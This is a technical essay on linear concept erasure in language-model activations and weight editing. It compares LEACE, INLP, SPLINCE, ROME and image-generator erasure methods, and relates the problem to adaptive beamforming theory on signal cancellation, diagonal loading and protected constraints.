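In the first two rows, deleting random directions hurt more than deleting the ones INLP had found, so the drop under INLP can't show that BERT uses the property. Deleting 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional activation leaves nothing. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.1% when only as many random directions were deleted as mean projection or LEACE removed, so the drop under those two methods can be attributed to the property. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues call the two "highly comparable" and suggest trying mean projection first because it needs less computation. There is a reasonable case for LEACE, though, since it did less damage on all three properties.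 The choice of filter should matter here because the layer that predicts the words was frozen.

A poor removal method can also mislead researchers about where a model uses a concept. In BERT, *LEACE* found that erasing part of speech with its own method did the most harm at layer 11. INLP, which removed 360 dimensions compared with LEACE's 17, had its largest effect at layer 6.

A few extreme points can move a mean a long way. Suppose that after an edit 90 members of one class sit at 1 on some axis and the other ten at −9, while the whole second class sits at 0. Both means are 0, so the concept is linearly guarded for the convex losses that the theorem covers. Yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced sample correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing the mean with the Tukey median, a central point that outliers barely affect, and they prove that any linear classifier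 must then make at least a certain number of errors. But the Tukey median is very slow to compute in high dimensions, and they recommend the mean in practice. Checking for outliers before averaging is simpler than using the Tukey median, which would also give up the exact equality of means that linear guardedness requires.

### Signal cancellation through mismatch

An MVDR filter has only one reason to pass the wanted source, which is the constraint. If the constraint points slightly to one side, the real source looks like an interferer, and the filter lowers its output power by cancelling it. Vorobyov explains that even a very small pointing error can have this effect, and lists many other causes, such as badly calibrated sensors and distortion of the wave on its way to the array. (Correlation between sources can cause cancellation too, even when the direction is exact.)

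The counterpart for an edit is easy to derive. Let g and ĝ have length 1, let the noise have variance 1 in every direction, and let the concept's amplitude have variance q, its signal-to-noise ratio. Then S = I + q·ggᵀ, and its inverse is

S⁻¹ = I − q/(1 + q) · ggᵀ

The filter aimed at ĝ is w = S⁻¹ĝ/(ĝᵀS⁻¹ĝ). Since gᵀĝ = cos e, its response to the true concept has the numerator cos e/(1 + q) and the denominator (1 + q sin² e)/(1 + q), so

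wᵀg = cos e / (1 + q sin² e)

At e = 10 degrees and q = 100, the filter's response is 0.25, so it detects only a quarter of the concept and the edit subtracts only that much. This leaves g − 0.25ĝ, which has length 0.76, or −2.4 dB. Plain projection with the same wrong direction would have reduced the concept to −15 dB.

| Error in the direction | Plain projection | MVDR filter, q = 10 | MVDR filter, q = 100 |
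|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | −35.2 dB | −35.0 dB | −29.3 dB |
| 5 degrees | −21.2 dB | −19.0 dB | −7.2 dB |
| 10 degrees | −15.2 dB | −10.9 dB | −2.4 dB |

Stronger concepts are therefore harder to remove with a mismatched filter. Cancellation becomes the main source of error once q sin e exceeds about 1. For q = 100, this happens at e = 0.57 degrees.

A ratio of 100 is high, since it puts the class means of a balanced yes/no concept 20 standard deviations apart. When the means are five standard deviations apart, q is 6.25, and a 10-degree error leaves the concept at −12.6 dB, not much worse than plain projection. But that result assumes equal noise in all directions. If the error in ĝ points in a direction with a tenth of the noise, the filter can cancel the concept by weighting that direction, which adds little noise. Its response to the concept then drops from 0.83 to 0.31, and the concept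 remains at −3.2 dB even with the means five standard deviations apart.

### When the mismatch arises

None of this happens if g and S come from the same labelled activations. The covariance of a sample with two classes splits exactly into two parts:

S = S₀ + p(1 − p)ĝĝᵀ

S₀ is again the within-class covariance, p is the share of examples that have the concept, and ĝ is the difference between the sample means. The between-class part of the covariance lies exactly along ĝ, so it has no effect on the filter. *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, a copy of the software's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, describes this arrangement, with one routine collecting both sets of statistics from the same batches.

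The exact guarantee also covers only that sample, because LEACE makes the means equal on the data used to fit it but not automatically on unseen data (He, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Erasing the Wrong Thing*). An optimal linear probe fitted on the same data scores exactly at chance by construction, so its score can't be used to judge erasure on new activations.

The danger comes from estimating g and S from different data. Labels are scarce and unlabelled text is plentiful, so a researcher might estimate g from a few hundred labelled sentences and S from millions of unlabelled words. Each estimate may be good for its own data, but the covariance includes variation along the concept's direction in the unlabelled text, which lies at some angle to ĝ.

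That angle could be large even within one model. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) extracted concept directions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and added them to its activations to change what it wrote. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens (the units of text a model reads). For concepts such as a fear of marriage, this worked about 75% of the time with directions taken from one of these tokens and about 9% of the time with directions taken from another. They didn't report angles, and they tested adding directions rather than removing them. Still, it is better not to combine a direction from one token with a covariance pooled over all of them.

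If the data behind S are labelled, the simplest precaution is to subtract each class's mean before computing the covariance. This removes the between-class part, whatever its direction. It works only partly if the concept also varies within a class. For example, texts labelled "happy" differ in how happy they are, and that variation stays in S₀ along the true g.

### Samples for the covariance, and diagonal loading

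Radar engineers use the Reed–Mallett–Brennan rule to decide how many samples S needs. As Vorobyov states it, an array of M sensors that estimates the covariance from at least 2M snapshots loses on average no more than 3 dB of its output signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio. For activations with d dimensions, the equivalent is 2d samples, which is 1,536 for the base version of BERT and 8,192 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. This should rarely be a problem, because unlabelled activations are easy to collect. *LEACE* used about 4.2 million tokens to fit its edits to large language models. However, neighbouring tokens resemble one another, so there are fewer independent samples than tokens.

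For an edit, a 3 dB loss means the filter's output contains twice as much power from everything other than the concept. The edit then moves activations further than necessary, which damages other concepts. The loss doesn't leave more of the concept behind, because the filter's response to ĝ is exactly 1 however inaccurate S is.

The rule assumes that the snapshots contain none of the wanted signal, a condition that can be met in some radars but not in most other arrays. According to Vorobyov, the signal's presence can slow convergence dramatically even if its steering vector is known exactly, and the rule then no longer holds. Someone who edits activations and has labels for the concept is in a better position than most array engineers, because subtracting each class's mean from its activations leaves data that is nearly free of the signal.

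The standard remedy for errors in both S and the direction is diagonal loading, which replaces S with S + γI. This is equivalent to adding a penalty of γ times the filter's squared length, which discourages the filter from cancelling something close to its own target, because only a long filter can do that. In the mismatch example, the loaded covariance is (1 + γ)I + q·ggᵀ. Since scaling S doesn't change the filter, loading reduces the signal-to-noise ratio from q to q/(1 + γ). With γ = 9, the effective ratio falls from 100 to 10, and the concept drops from −2.4 dB to −10.9 dB. Vorobyov reports that the best loading found in practice for arrays is twice the noise power. In this example, that loading (γ = 2) would lower the concept to only −5.6 dB, so it is not a safe default for an edit.

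As the loading γ grows, the filter approaches that of plain projection and stops suppressing other concepts. In the cat and happy example, γ = 9 raises the filter's response to happy from 0.089 to 0.38, compared with 0.6 for plain projection. The edit still achieves linear guardedness on the fitting data at any loading, because that depends only on wᵀĝ = 1, but loading removes LEACE's guarantee of the smallest change.

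Choosing γ is the hard part. In one method that Vorobyov reviews, the engineer assumes that the true steering vector lies within some distance of the presumed one and requires a response of at least 1 to every vector in that range. The solution is diagonal loading, with the amount set by the distance. An editor could base the distance on the expected error in ĝ and then rescale the filter to a response of exactly 1 to ĝ. This suggestion is based on the algebra and has not been tested.

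Covariance shrinkage, a statistical method closely related to loading, replaces S with (1 − α)S + αmI, where m is the average variance per dimension. Because scale doesn't matter, this is the same as loading with γ = αm/(1 − α). Using the shrunk covariance in the LEACE formula therefore preserves the guarantee on the fitting data, just as loading does. However, automatic shrinkage methods pick α to reduce the sampling error in S, so α goes to zero as the sample grows, even though more data for S doesn't remove mismatch. In 768 dimensions, matching γ = 9 in the example takes α = 0.89, and no automatic method would choose that with a million samples. Shrinkage is a sensible default for small samples, but the amount of loading needed to protect against a wrong direction has to be chosen separately.

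### How many labels the direction needs

For the direction itself, the limit is the number of labelled examples. Take n independent examples, half with the concept and half without, and let S now be the covariance within each class. Each class mean has an average squared error of 2 tr(S)/n, where the trace, tr(S), is the sum of the variances over all dimensions. The errors of the two means add, so relative to the squared length of g the squared error of ĝ is

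4 tr(S) / (n|g|²)

In many dimensions nearly all of this error is perpendicular to g, so it is roughly tan² e.

Suppose d = 1,000, each dimension has variance 1, and the class means are five standard deviations apart. The relative squared error is then 4,000/(25n) = 160/n. With 400 labels, the number of statements Davarmanesh and colleagues used for each concept, the typical angle would be 32 degrees, and plain projection would leave the concept at −5.4 dB. Reducing the angle to 10 degrees takes about 5,100 labels, and reducing it to 1 degree takes about 525,000. Each further 20 dB of depth requires a hundred times as many labels.

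Real activations should need fewer labels than this, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. If almost all the variance in the example were in 50 of the 1,000 dimensions, the trace would be about 50, and reaching an error of 10 degrees would take about 260 labels. The trace is easy to compute from the data, so there is no need to guess the effective dimension.

This saving does not extend to a classifier retrained on the edited activations, because such a classifier can amplify low-variance directions, where a tiny leftover difference may still be large relative to the noise. We therefore measure the error in ĝ in units of the noise in each direction, so every dimension contributes equally, however small its variance. If the error is small compared with the original separation, the squared distance between the class means after the edit, measured in standard deviations,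 is about 4d/n. This distance doesn't depend on the strength of the concept or the shape of S, and it is the same for plain projection, LEACE and SPLINCE if they remove the same ĝ.

With Gaussian noise, limiting the best possible linear classifier to 55% accuracy on new data takes about 63 labelled examples per dimension, or roughly 49,000 for BERT-base. The biographies used to test gender removal include 255,710 training examples, which is more than enough. A few hundred hand-labelled sentences are far too few to meet this standard, even if removal based on them weakens the concept enough for the frozen layers that follow.

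## Choosing which concepts to protect, and what protection costs

SPLINCE adds explicit protection to LEACE, but this protection has a drawback. The size of the drawback depends partly on how many concepts are protected, but mostly on how close their directions are to g.

### Counting constraints

Each protected direction u removes one degree of freedom from the filter, as Van Veen and Buckley point out for linear constraints in general. A filter with d weights, one constraint for g and K constraints for the protected directions has d − 1 − K degrees of freedom left. In BERT-base, where d = 768, protecting 100 directions leaves 667.

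A concept with many classes needs many directions. The fine part-of-speech tags that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased from BERT took up 45 directions, so protecting them while removing another concept would use about 45 degrees of freedom.

The filter can suppress unnamed concepts only with its remaining degrees of freedom. Vorobyov describes the same drawback in arrays, where extra constraints use up degrees of freedom that the beamformer may need to suppress interference. Once K reaches d − 1, as in the two-dimensional cat and happy example, the constraints alone determine the filter and the covariance has no effect.

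### When exact protection is impossible

Suppose that g is a combination of the protected directions:

g = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + c_K u_K

Exact protection means that Puᵢ = uᵢ for every one of them. Since P is linear, it follows that

Pg = c₁Pu₁ + … + c_K Pu_K = c₁u₁ + … + c_K u_K = g

But exact removal requires Pg = 0, and g is not zero. No linear edit can do both.

This can happen even when none of the protected concepts is especially close to g. Take cat at (1, 0) and happy at (0.6, 0.8) again, and add "sleepy" at (0.6, −0.8). Happy plus sleepy is (1.2, 0), which is 1.2 times cat, so an edit that removes cat can't protect both. It can protect either one alone with a filter of length 1.25.

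Under superposition, a network has more concept directions than dimensions. The other directions usually span the whole space even without g, so g is a combination of them. No edit can then remove g's concept and keep all the others exactly, so someone has to decide which concepts matter most.

Software may not report the contradiction. Even if the true directions are linearly dependent, estimation errors usually make the estimated protected directions and g linearly independent, as long as there are no more than d vectors in total, counting g. The LCMV formula then still returns a filter w, but an extremely long one. Checking the length of w each time a constraint is added can reveal the problem.

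The proof covers only linear edits. A gated edit, which acts only when the target seems to be present, can avoid the limit it proves, but only to the extent that the gate opens for the right inputs.

### The price of closeness

Let g and u have length 1 and inner product ρ. Then u = ρg + √(1 − ρ²)·s, where s is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to g. If the edit removes g and keeps u, applying P to both sides gives u = √(1 − ρ²)·Ps, so

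Ps = u / √(1 − ρ²)

The edit has to stretch s by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 at ρ = 0.6, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. *Hidden not Deleted* proves that no such edit can have a smaller maximum amplification, and that no edit can meet both requirements when ρ = 1 or −1.

The same number is the length of the shortest filter with response 1 to g and 0 to u. If g has length 1, the edit P = I − gwᵀ amplifies its input by at most |w|, so the white noise gain |w|² is the square of the worst-case amplification. (Some engineers define white noise gain the other way up. In *On the Extension of Differential Beamforming Theory to Arbitrary Planar Arrays* (2025), for example, a larger value means a more robust beamformer.)

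If the noise has variance 1 in every direction before the edit, the edit changes the variance only along g, where it becomes |w|² − 1. At ρ = 0.99 this is 49. In 768 dimensions the total noise power rises only from 768 to 816, or about 6%. But a later layer that reads cat along g receives a random number with a standard deviation of 7 instead of the constant that plain projection would give.

A long filter is also more sensitive to errors in the protected direction. If the estimate of u is off by an angle e, the response to the true u can be as large as |w| sin e. With |w| = 7.1, an error of one degree can leave a response of 0.12. Array engineers use white noise gain in much the same way, to measure how much misplaced or mismatched sensors will affect the output.

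With several protected directions, let Q be the matrix that projects onto everything perpendicular to all of them. If S is the identity, the LCMV filter is

w = Qg / (gᵀQg)

and its white noise gain is 1/|Qg|². The price depends on how much of g lies outside the space that the protected directions span. For K random directions, Q keeps on average a fraction 1 − K/d of the squared length of g, so the gain is about 1/(1 − K/d). In 768 dimensions, protecting 77 random directions raises the gain by 11%, protecting 384 doubles it, and protecting 691 multiplies it by ten.

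The two formulas give the same penalty for protecting one neighbour with inner product ρ to the target as for protecting ρ²d random directions. In BERT, protecting a single neighbour at 0.9 is equivalent to protecting 622 random directions. The concepts people most want to protect are often related to the target, such as other animals when the target is cat, so the number of constraints is a poor guide to the penalty.

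Diagonal loading can't avoid this. It guarantees a minimum level of white noise rejection, according to *Comparative analysis of WNG-DF compromising beamformers* (2025), but it can't make the filter shorter than the constraints allow. If the constraints force the filter to be long, the only remedy is to relax them.

### Removal, protection or no amplification

An edit can remove g completely, leave a neighbour u unchanged and never amplify its input only if g and u are perpendicular. Otherwise, it can have any two of these properties. The table gives one edit for each pair of properties, with ρ = 0.9.

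| Edit | Length left of g | Change to u | Largest amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain projection along g | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| I − gwᵀ, where w has a null at u | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Plain projection along g − ρu | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The vector g − ρu is the part of g perpendicular to u, so projecting it out leaves u unchanged and reduces g to ρu, which points along the protected concept. Projecting out the cat probe had the same effect in the INLP example.

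*Hidden not Deleted* also covers compromises. If an edit changes u by at most δ, leaves at most a length ε of g and amplifies by at most A, then

δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − A√(1 − ρ²)

When ρ = 0.9, any edit that removes g completely without amplification must change u by at least 0.56. Plain projection changes it by 0.9, but a better edit exists. It deletes g, which leaves a shortened remnant of u pointing along s, and then rotates that remnant back towards u. In the cat and happy example, plain projection turns happy into (0, 0.8), while this edit turns it into (0.48, 0.64), which has the original direction and 80% of the original length. The drawback is that the edit also rotates any other concept pointing along s.

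### Partial protection is cheap

There is a whole range of filters between plain projection and an exact null. Keep g at length 1, so that plain projection's filter is g itself, and let w₁ be the shortest filter with nulls at all the protected directions. Both have response 1 to g, and so does every mixture

w = g + f(w₁ − g)

where f runs from 0 to 1. The mixture lowers the response to every protected direction by the fraction f. Because w₁ − g is perpendicular to g, its squared length is

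|w|² = 1 + f²(|w₁|² − 1)

Halving the damage therefore adds only a quarter of the extra noise that an exact null would add. For a neighbour at ρ = 0.99, it raises the white noise gain from 1 to 13, while an exact null raises it to 50. Every setting removes g completely, because wᵀg stays at 1.

For a single protected direction, adding κ·uuᵀ to the covariance produces the same family of filters. This is equivalent to assuming that happy varies more in the data than it does, and the filter approaches the exact null as κ grows. The covariance version has the advantage that each protected concept can have its own weight.

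Designers of the earliest adaptive beamformers made a similar compromise. Van Veen and Buckley note that zero response to every interferer is often impossible or greatly increases noise, so designers usually minimise total output power instead of requiring nulls. Partial protection is probably the better default for edits too when a concept is close to the target. An exact null makes more sense when the concept is nearly perpendicular to g, because it then has almost no drawback.

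### Opposite directions in a small network

*Hidden not Deleted* tests the worst case, ρ = −1, in small autoencoders, networks trained to compress their input and then reconstruct it. Each network compresses 16 input features, each present 10% of the time, into four dimensions. The experimenters gave two of the features, A and B, exactly opposite directions. A nonlinear output layer can still partly distinguish them by treating positive values on their shared line as B and negative values as A, but a linear edit that deletes the line deletes both features.

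In 30 such networks, LEACE reduced detection of B to chance. It raised the mean squared error of A's output from 0.0203 to 0.0440, while plain projection along B's direction raised it to 0.0457. The average error over all 15 features other than B rose much less under LEACE, from 0.0228 to 0.0270.

Although A's error only doubled, A was in effect lost. Features that are present have values spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, so an output fixed at zero would have an error of about 0.041. After either edit, the network's output for A was slightly worse than that. (Retraining only B's output left A unharmed, but it hid B instead of removing it.)

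Opposite pairs can also form on their own. The experimenters trained 1,200 more autoencoders without imposing any directions. The cosine similarity between the directions for A and B fell below −0.9 in 13 of 240 runs when the two features occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 runs when they never occurred together. Part of this increase may be because the change to the data also made both features slightly rarer. The result still suggests that two concepts that never appear in the same text, such as two values of one attribute, are good candidates for being represented as opposite directions along the same line.

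### The concepts nobody names

Most concepts will never be on a list of concepts to protect. How well LEACE preserves them depends on their variance q, through the earlier formula ρ/(1 + q(1 − ρ²)). For a yes/no concept, q depends on how often the concept occurs. If a fraction p of the texts are happy, and being happy shifts the activation by ten noise standard deviations, then q = 100p(1 − p).

With ρ = 0.6 and half of the texts happy, q is 25 and the response is 0.035. If only one text in a thousand is happy, q falls to 0.1 and the response rises to 0.56, close to the 0.6 of plain projection. The concept is just as strong in those rare texts, so they are damaged almost as much as under plain projection. Ordinary benchmarks will probably miss this because they also contain few such texts. Adding more of them to the data used to compute S would help, and so would adding a κ·uuᵀ term for each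 rare concept that matters.

If every concept is equally worth keeping, however often it occurs, the quantity to minimise is instead the average of (wᵀu)² over all concepts. This equals wᵀMw, where M is the average of uuᵀ, and the solution is the MVDR filter with M in place of S. If the concepts are very many directions of length 1, spread evenly, M is close to I/d and the average squared damage is |w|²/d. Plain projection has the shortest filter, so it minimises this damage, at 1/d. In 768 dimensions, a typical concept changes by 3.6% of its length.

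LEACE's advantage over plain projection therefore depends on the important concepts varying the most. This may well be true for predicting words in ordinary text, where LEACE did less damage to BERT than mean projection did. It is less likely to hold for an edit that has to work on unusual inputs.

Explicit protection also shifts damage onto unprotected concepts. In the evenly spread case, protecting K random directions raises the average squared damage to those concepts from 1/d to about 1/(d − K), so protecting 384 directions in BERT would double it.

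The user can choose which concepts to protect before applying the edit. The damage the LEACE filter would do to a concept is g(wᵀu), so checking each candidate takes a single inner product. Candidates with a response near zero need no constraint. The user can constrain the others in order of importance and stop when the filter becomes too long.

### Protected lists in weight editing

The same filters appear in methods that change a network's weights instead of its activations. Rank-one model editing (ROME), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, alters a single fact in a language model, such as the city where a landmark is located. It treats one weight matrix W as a lookup table. An incoming activation k (the key) represents the landmark, and the output Wk (the value) encodes facts about it. The edit must map k to a new value v while changing the outputs for other keys as little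 as possible.

If C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, each row of the change to W is again an MVDR problem, with a fixed response to k and the least power over all other keys. The solution is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)wᵀ, with w = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is ROME's update, and w is the MVDR filter with k in place of g. Setting v = 0 gives W′ = W(I − kwᵀ), which is the earlier removal edit applied directly to the weights. The only difference is that ROME doesn't subtract the mean before computing C.

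Unified Concept Editing (UCE) uses a similar formula in image generators. These models turn each word of a prompt into a vector, and weight matrices then pass the information on to the image. To erase a concept, UCE maps its vector c to the output of a harmless substitute, such as "temple" for "church", and adds a squared penalty for changing the outputs of protected words. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting filter as N⁻¹c, where N is the sum of ccᵀ and the matching products for the protected words. This filter points in the MVDR direction, but its response to c is generally below 1 because UCE treats erasure as a penalty too. UCE can therefore erase the concept incompletely and still change the outputs of protected words.

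Zhang and colleagues replace the protection penalty with exact constraints. For one target, their filter is Qc/(cᵀQc), the shortest filter that passes the target and gives zero output for every protected word. Speech engineers call it the linearly constrained delay-and-sum beamformer. It doesn't use the covariance, and *A Low-Cost Robust Distributed Linearly Constrained Beamformer for Wireless Acoustic Sensor Networks* (2017) warns that it can't control interferers that are missing from its constraints.

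In the main test, Zhang and colleagues erased ten objects one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 while trying to keep the other nine. Before the edits, a classifier recognised the target in 85.9% of the images. The figure fell to 7.8% with UCE and 0.8% with double projections. Accuracy on the other objects dropped by 6.7 percentage points with UCE and 2.4 with double projections.

The difference in erasure is mostly an artefact of UCE's official code, which edits only the last word of a phrase. For "golf ball" it changed "ball", and the generator kept drawing golf balls. On the eight targets that remain after excluding golf balls and cassette players, the two most affected objects, UCE leaves 1.3% and double projections 0.8%. More of the difference in protection remains on those eight targets, with drops of 5.0 points for UCE and 1.9 for double projections.

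Exact protection should have prevented any drop, but the constraints protect the bare vector for a word, and the edited layers receive that vector after the text encoder has added the word's position and mixed in information from neighbouring words. In FLUX, a newer generator, Zhang and colleagues edited the word vectors before this mixing. Accuracy on the target fell from 90.6% to 1.0%, and the other objects lost only 0.6 points. With UCE, accuracy on the target fell only to 23.9%, and the others lost 2.2 points.

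The paper also reports a test that erased cassette players from FLUX and measured the effect on seven other categories, including elephants and volleyballs. The average drop was 0.4 points, compared with 4.4 for UCE. The paper is inconsistent about whether these categories were on the protected list, so the result may not apply to concepts left off it.

For long lists, Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only the main directions that the listed concepts share. This uses fewer degrees of freedom, and the damage to each listed concept has an upper bound that shrinks as more directions are protected. They also cite earlier work in which erasing a concept mainly affected a small group of related ones, so protecting a few closely related concepts may be enough.

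### Long runs of edits

*RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers reporting that many weight edits in a row can degrade a model's general abilities. ROME's formula suggests one reason. Each edit changes the output for an unrelated key k′ by (v − Wk)(wᵀk′), and the MVDR filter makes wᵀk′ small on average but not zero. A thousand similar edits disturb a typical output about 32 times as much as one edit if the changes point in unrelated directions, because their squared lengths add, and a thousand times as much if they all point the same way.

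Later edits can also undo earlier ones, because the formula doesn't require the new filter to ignore the keys of previous edits. Linear edits to activations don't have this problem when they run one after another, because once P₁ has mapped g₁ to zero, P₂P₁g₁ is zero for any P₂.

AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2025, restricts every weight change to the null space of the keys to be preserved, meaning the directions perpendicular to all of them. Each edit then causes zero disturbance to those keys, so none accumulates. But all the edits have to share the remaining directions. If the preserved keys span r of the d dimensions, only d − r independent new keys can receive arbitrary new values, and an edit needs a longer filter the more its key lies within the preserved space. Keys from a large sample of real text usually span all d dimensions, at least weakly, so the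 method has to treat directions with little variance as empty, which makes the protection approximate.

### Giving up part of the removal

Other recent methods for image generators avoid amplification and accept incomplete removal instead. CARE, by Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, edits the activations that carry information from the prompt to the image. It records the target's vector t and the vectors of a few concepts to keep, called anchors, and computes

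h = (B + γI)⁻¹t

where B is the average of bbᵀ over the anchors b. This is the direction of an MVDR filter with diagonal loading. Instead of pairing the filter with t, as LEACE would, CARE projects out h itself. As γ approaches zero, h turns into the part of t perpendicular to all the anchors, and the edit becomes the one in the last row of the earlier table. Anchors pass unchanged, and so does whatever the target shares with them.

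Upman and colleagues compare CARE with AdaVD, an earlier method that projects out t. They measure erasure with the CLIP score, which rates how well an image matches the target's name, and preservation with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much images of other concepts differ from the unedited model's. Lower is better for both. Erasing Snoopy lowered the CLIP score from 28.5 to 20.3 with AdaVD and to 19.4 with CARE. The FID for Mickey Mouse was 5.7 with AdaVD and 4.4 with CARE.

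An edit designed to remove less erases better in these tests, probably because they measure whether a picture still looks like Snoopy, and the part that Snoopy shares with other cartoon characters doesn't determine that. A linear probe could still use the shared part, so a good CLIP score is not evidence of linear guardedness.

A smaller experiment tests the effect of increasing protection when removing the actor Bruce Lee and keeping Tom Cruise. AdaVD corresponds to an infinitely large γ.

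| γ | CLIP score, Bruce Lee | FID, Tom Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVD | 18.95 | 11.72 |
| 1.00 | 17.65 | 10.06 |
| 0.50 | 17.27 | 7.56 |
| 0.20 | 17.19 | 6.53 |
| 0.10 | 30.01 | 4.42 |
| 0.05 | 29.99 | 4.09 |

When γ is below 0.20, the erasure fails almost completely, as the unedited model scores about 31. The geometry predicts that erasure weakens at small γ, but not this suddenly, because h changes smoothly with γ. Anyone using this kind of edit should therefore test several settings for each target. The choice of anchors also affects erasure. Bruce Lee's CLIP score was 22.9 with anchors closely related to him, compared with 17.2 for a set chosen without reference to him. This is a milder form of the impossibility result, in which the anchors together cover much of the target's direction, so protecting them also protects the target.

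RASteer, a method by Wu and colleagues, adjusts the amount of protection automatically. It starts with the difference of means between prompts with and without the target. It then computes the overlap o, the share of this direction's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the concepts to keep. It removes a fraction 1 − o of the overlapping part from the direction and subtracts along the result, but only where the activation has a positive component in that direction.

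The rule gives up protection where it is hardest to provide. For a single neighbour with ρ = 0.3, the new direction has an inner product of only 0.03 with the neighbour. With ρ = 0.9, the inner product is still 0.86, hardly better than with no protection. This is a defensible way to guarantee erasure, but it leaves the concepts closest to the target largely unprotected.

The gate doesn't solve this problem either. When the target was Sonic and the concept to keep was Snoopy, the gate based on the unadjusted direction, at its default threshold, opened for 65% of the Snoopy activations and failed to open for 21% of the Sonic ones.

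Even so, the adjustment improved both erasure and preservation when Snoopy was the target. A classifier still recognised Snoopy in 25.4% of the images with the unadjusted direction, 12.1% after removing the whole overlapping part, and 10.8% with the automatic rule. The rule also reduced the FID for Mickey Mouse from 171 to 82. For Van Gogh's style, the two measures of erasure gave conflicting results. The classifier recognised the style in 32.9% of images under the automatic rule and 11.2% after full removal of the overlap, but the images made with full removal were closer to Van Gogh by CLIP score.

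## Removing a concept that occurs together with one you want to keep

Concepts that people want to separate often occur together. In a set of hospital X-rays that He and colleagues studied, 88% of the images with a chest tube also show a collapsed lung, so an edit that removes every trace of the tube is likely to remove signs of the collapsed lung too. Array engineers face a similar problem when an interferer carries the same signal as the source they want.

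### Interferers that copy the signal

Van Veen and Buckley note that signals at an array are often correlated because waves reach it by several paths. An echo of the wanted signal arrives from its own angle, so it has its own steering vector, but its waveform is a copy of the wanted signal's.

In the earlier two-sensor example, the wanted source had the pattern (1, 1) and the interferer (1, −1). If the interferer is an echo and both carry the same signal s, the sensor readings are (2s, 0). The MVDR filter must respond to the wanted source with 1, so its weights have to sum to 1. The weights (0, 1) satisfy this constraint, but their response to the echo is −1, so the two copies of the signal cancel. MVDR chooses these weights because they give zero output power, the lowest possible. If each sensor also has noise with a hundredth of the signal's power, the MVDR weights are very close to (0,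 1) and pass only 0.5% of the signal's amplitude, even though the steering vector is exactly right and the constraint holds.

If the interferer is partly correlated with the wanted signal, the filter partly cancels the wanted signal. When the two signals are equally strong, well above the noise and have a correlation of 0.9, the filter's response to the interferer is about −0.9. This reduces the wanted signal to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of its original amplitude. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 0.75. Bernard Widrow and colleagues analysed this kind of failure in *Signal Cancellation Phenomena in Adaptive Antennas* (1982).

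A standard fix is spatial smoothing, which Tie-Jun Shan and Thomas Kailath applied to adaptive beamforming in 1985. It requires evenly spaced sensors. With a third sensor added to the line, the wanted source produces (1, 1, 1), the echo produces (1, −1, 1) and the readings are (2s, 0, 2s). Sensors 1 and 2 read (2s, 0), while sensors 2 and 3 read (0, 2s). The wanted source produces (1, 1) in both pairs, but the echo produces (1, −1) in the first and (−1, 1) in the second. Averaging the two pairs' covariance matrices therefore cancels the terms that link the echo to the signal, leaving exactly the covariance of two unrelated sources. The MVDR filter becomes (1/2, 1/2), with a null at the echo. Smoothing uses up a degree of freedom, because the three sensors now supply a filter with only two weights.

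Smoothing works because moving one sensor along the array changes each source's pattern only by a constant factor. But the entries of an activation vector have no meaningful order, and nothing relates a concept's values in entries 1 to 500 to its values in entries 2 to 501.

The nearest substitute is to balance the data by sampling or reweighting examples so that the two concepts become independent. This makes estimates noisier when some combinations of the concepts are rare. For example, only 170 of the 1,423 X-rays with a chest tube show no collapsed lung. After reweighting, those 170 images account for 83% of the weight in the tube class, and the class mean is about as noisy as a mean of 243 equally weighted images.

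Balancing also changes only the estimate of the direction. The edit still has to work on data in which the two concepts occur together, and on that data the edit leaves a difference whichever filter is used.

### Two candidates for removal

Let W be the concept to keep, which we can call the task, and Z the concept to remove. Both are 0 or 1, and each adds a fixed vector to the activation:

x = tW + cZ + noise

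Let b be the rate of W among examples with Z minus its rate among examples without Z. If 90% of the men in a sample and 10% of the women are professors, b is 0.8. The difference of class means for Z is then

g = c + bt

because the group with Z also contains more of W. In a balanced sample b is zero and the same calculation gives c. An editor can therefore remove either g or c.

Removing g means Pg = 0, which implies Pc = −bPt. The edited activation is

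x′ = Pt(W − bZ) + noise

Both concepts now lie on one axis, with opposite signs. The two Z groups have the same mean overall, but among examples with the same W, their means differ by b times the length of Pt. In the example, the men include more professors, so the averages for men and women can match only if male professors look less like professors in the activations than female professors do. Anyone who knows a person's profession can use that gap to guess their gender.

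Removing c has the opposite result. Since Pc = 0, the edited activation is PtW plus noise, so Z makes no difference among examples with the same W. But across the population, the Z groups still differ by bPt because they contain different proportions of W. Both differences can vanish only if Pt = 0, which also removes the task concept.

The two concepts can interfere even if their directions are perpendicular. The table uses c = (1, 0), t = (0, 1) and b = 0.8, with each concept present in half of the examples. Each entry is the length of a difference between means.

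| Edit | Effect of the task at fixed Z | Effect of the concept at fixed W | Overall gap between Z groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.28 |
| Plain projection along g | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0 |
| SPLINCE | 3.56 | 2.85 | 0 |
| Remove g, keep t | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Plain projection along c | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Plain projection along g shortens the task effect by 22% and still leaves 62% of the concept among people in the same profession. SPLINCE also stretches the noise, so its values are less alarming than they look. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction before the edit, the task effect is 0.78 standard deviations after any of the three edits that remove g.

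### The incompatibility theorem

He and colleagues prove that this conflict doesn't depend on the additive model. If b is not zero and the edited activations are linearly guarded against Z, then any linear score whose mean depends on W also has a mean that depends on Z when W is fixed.

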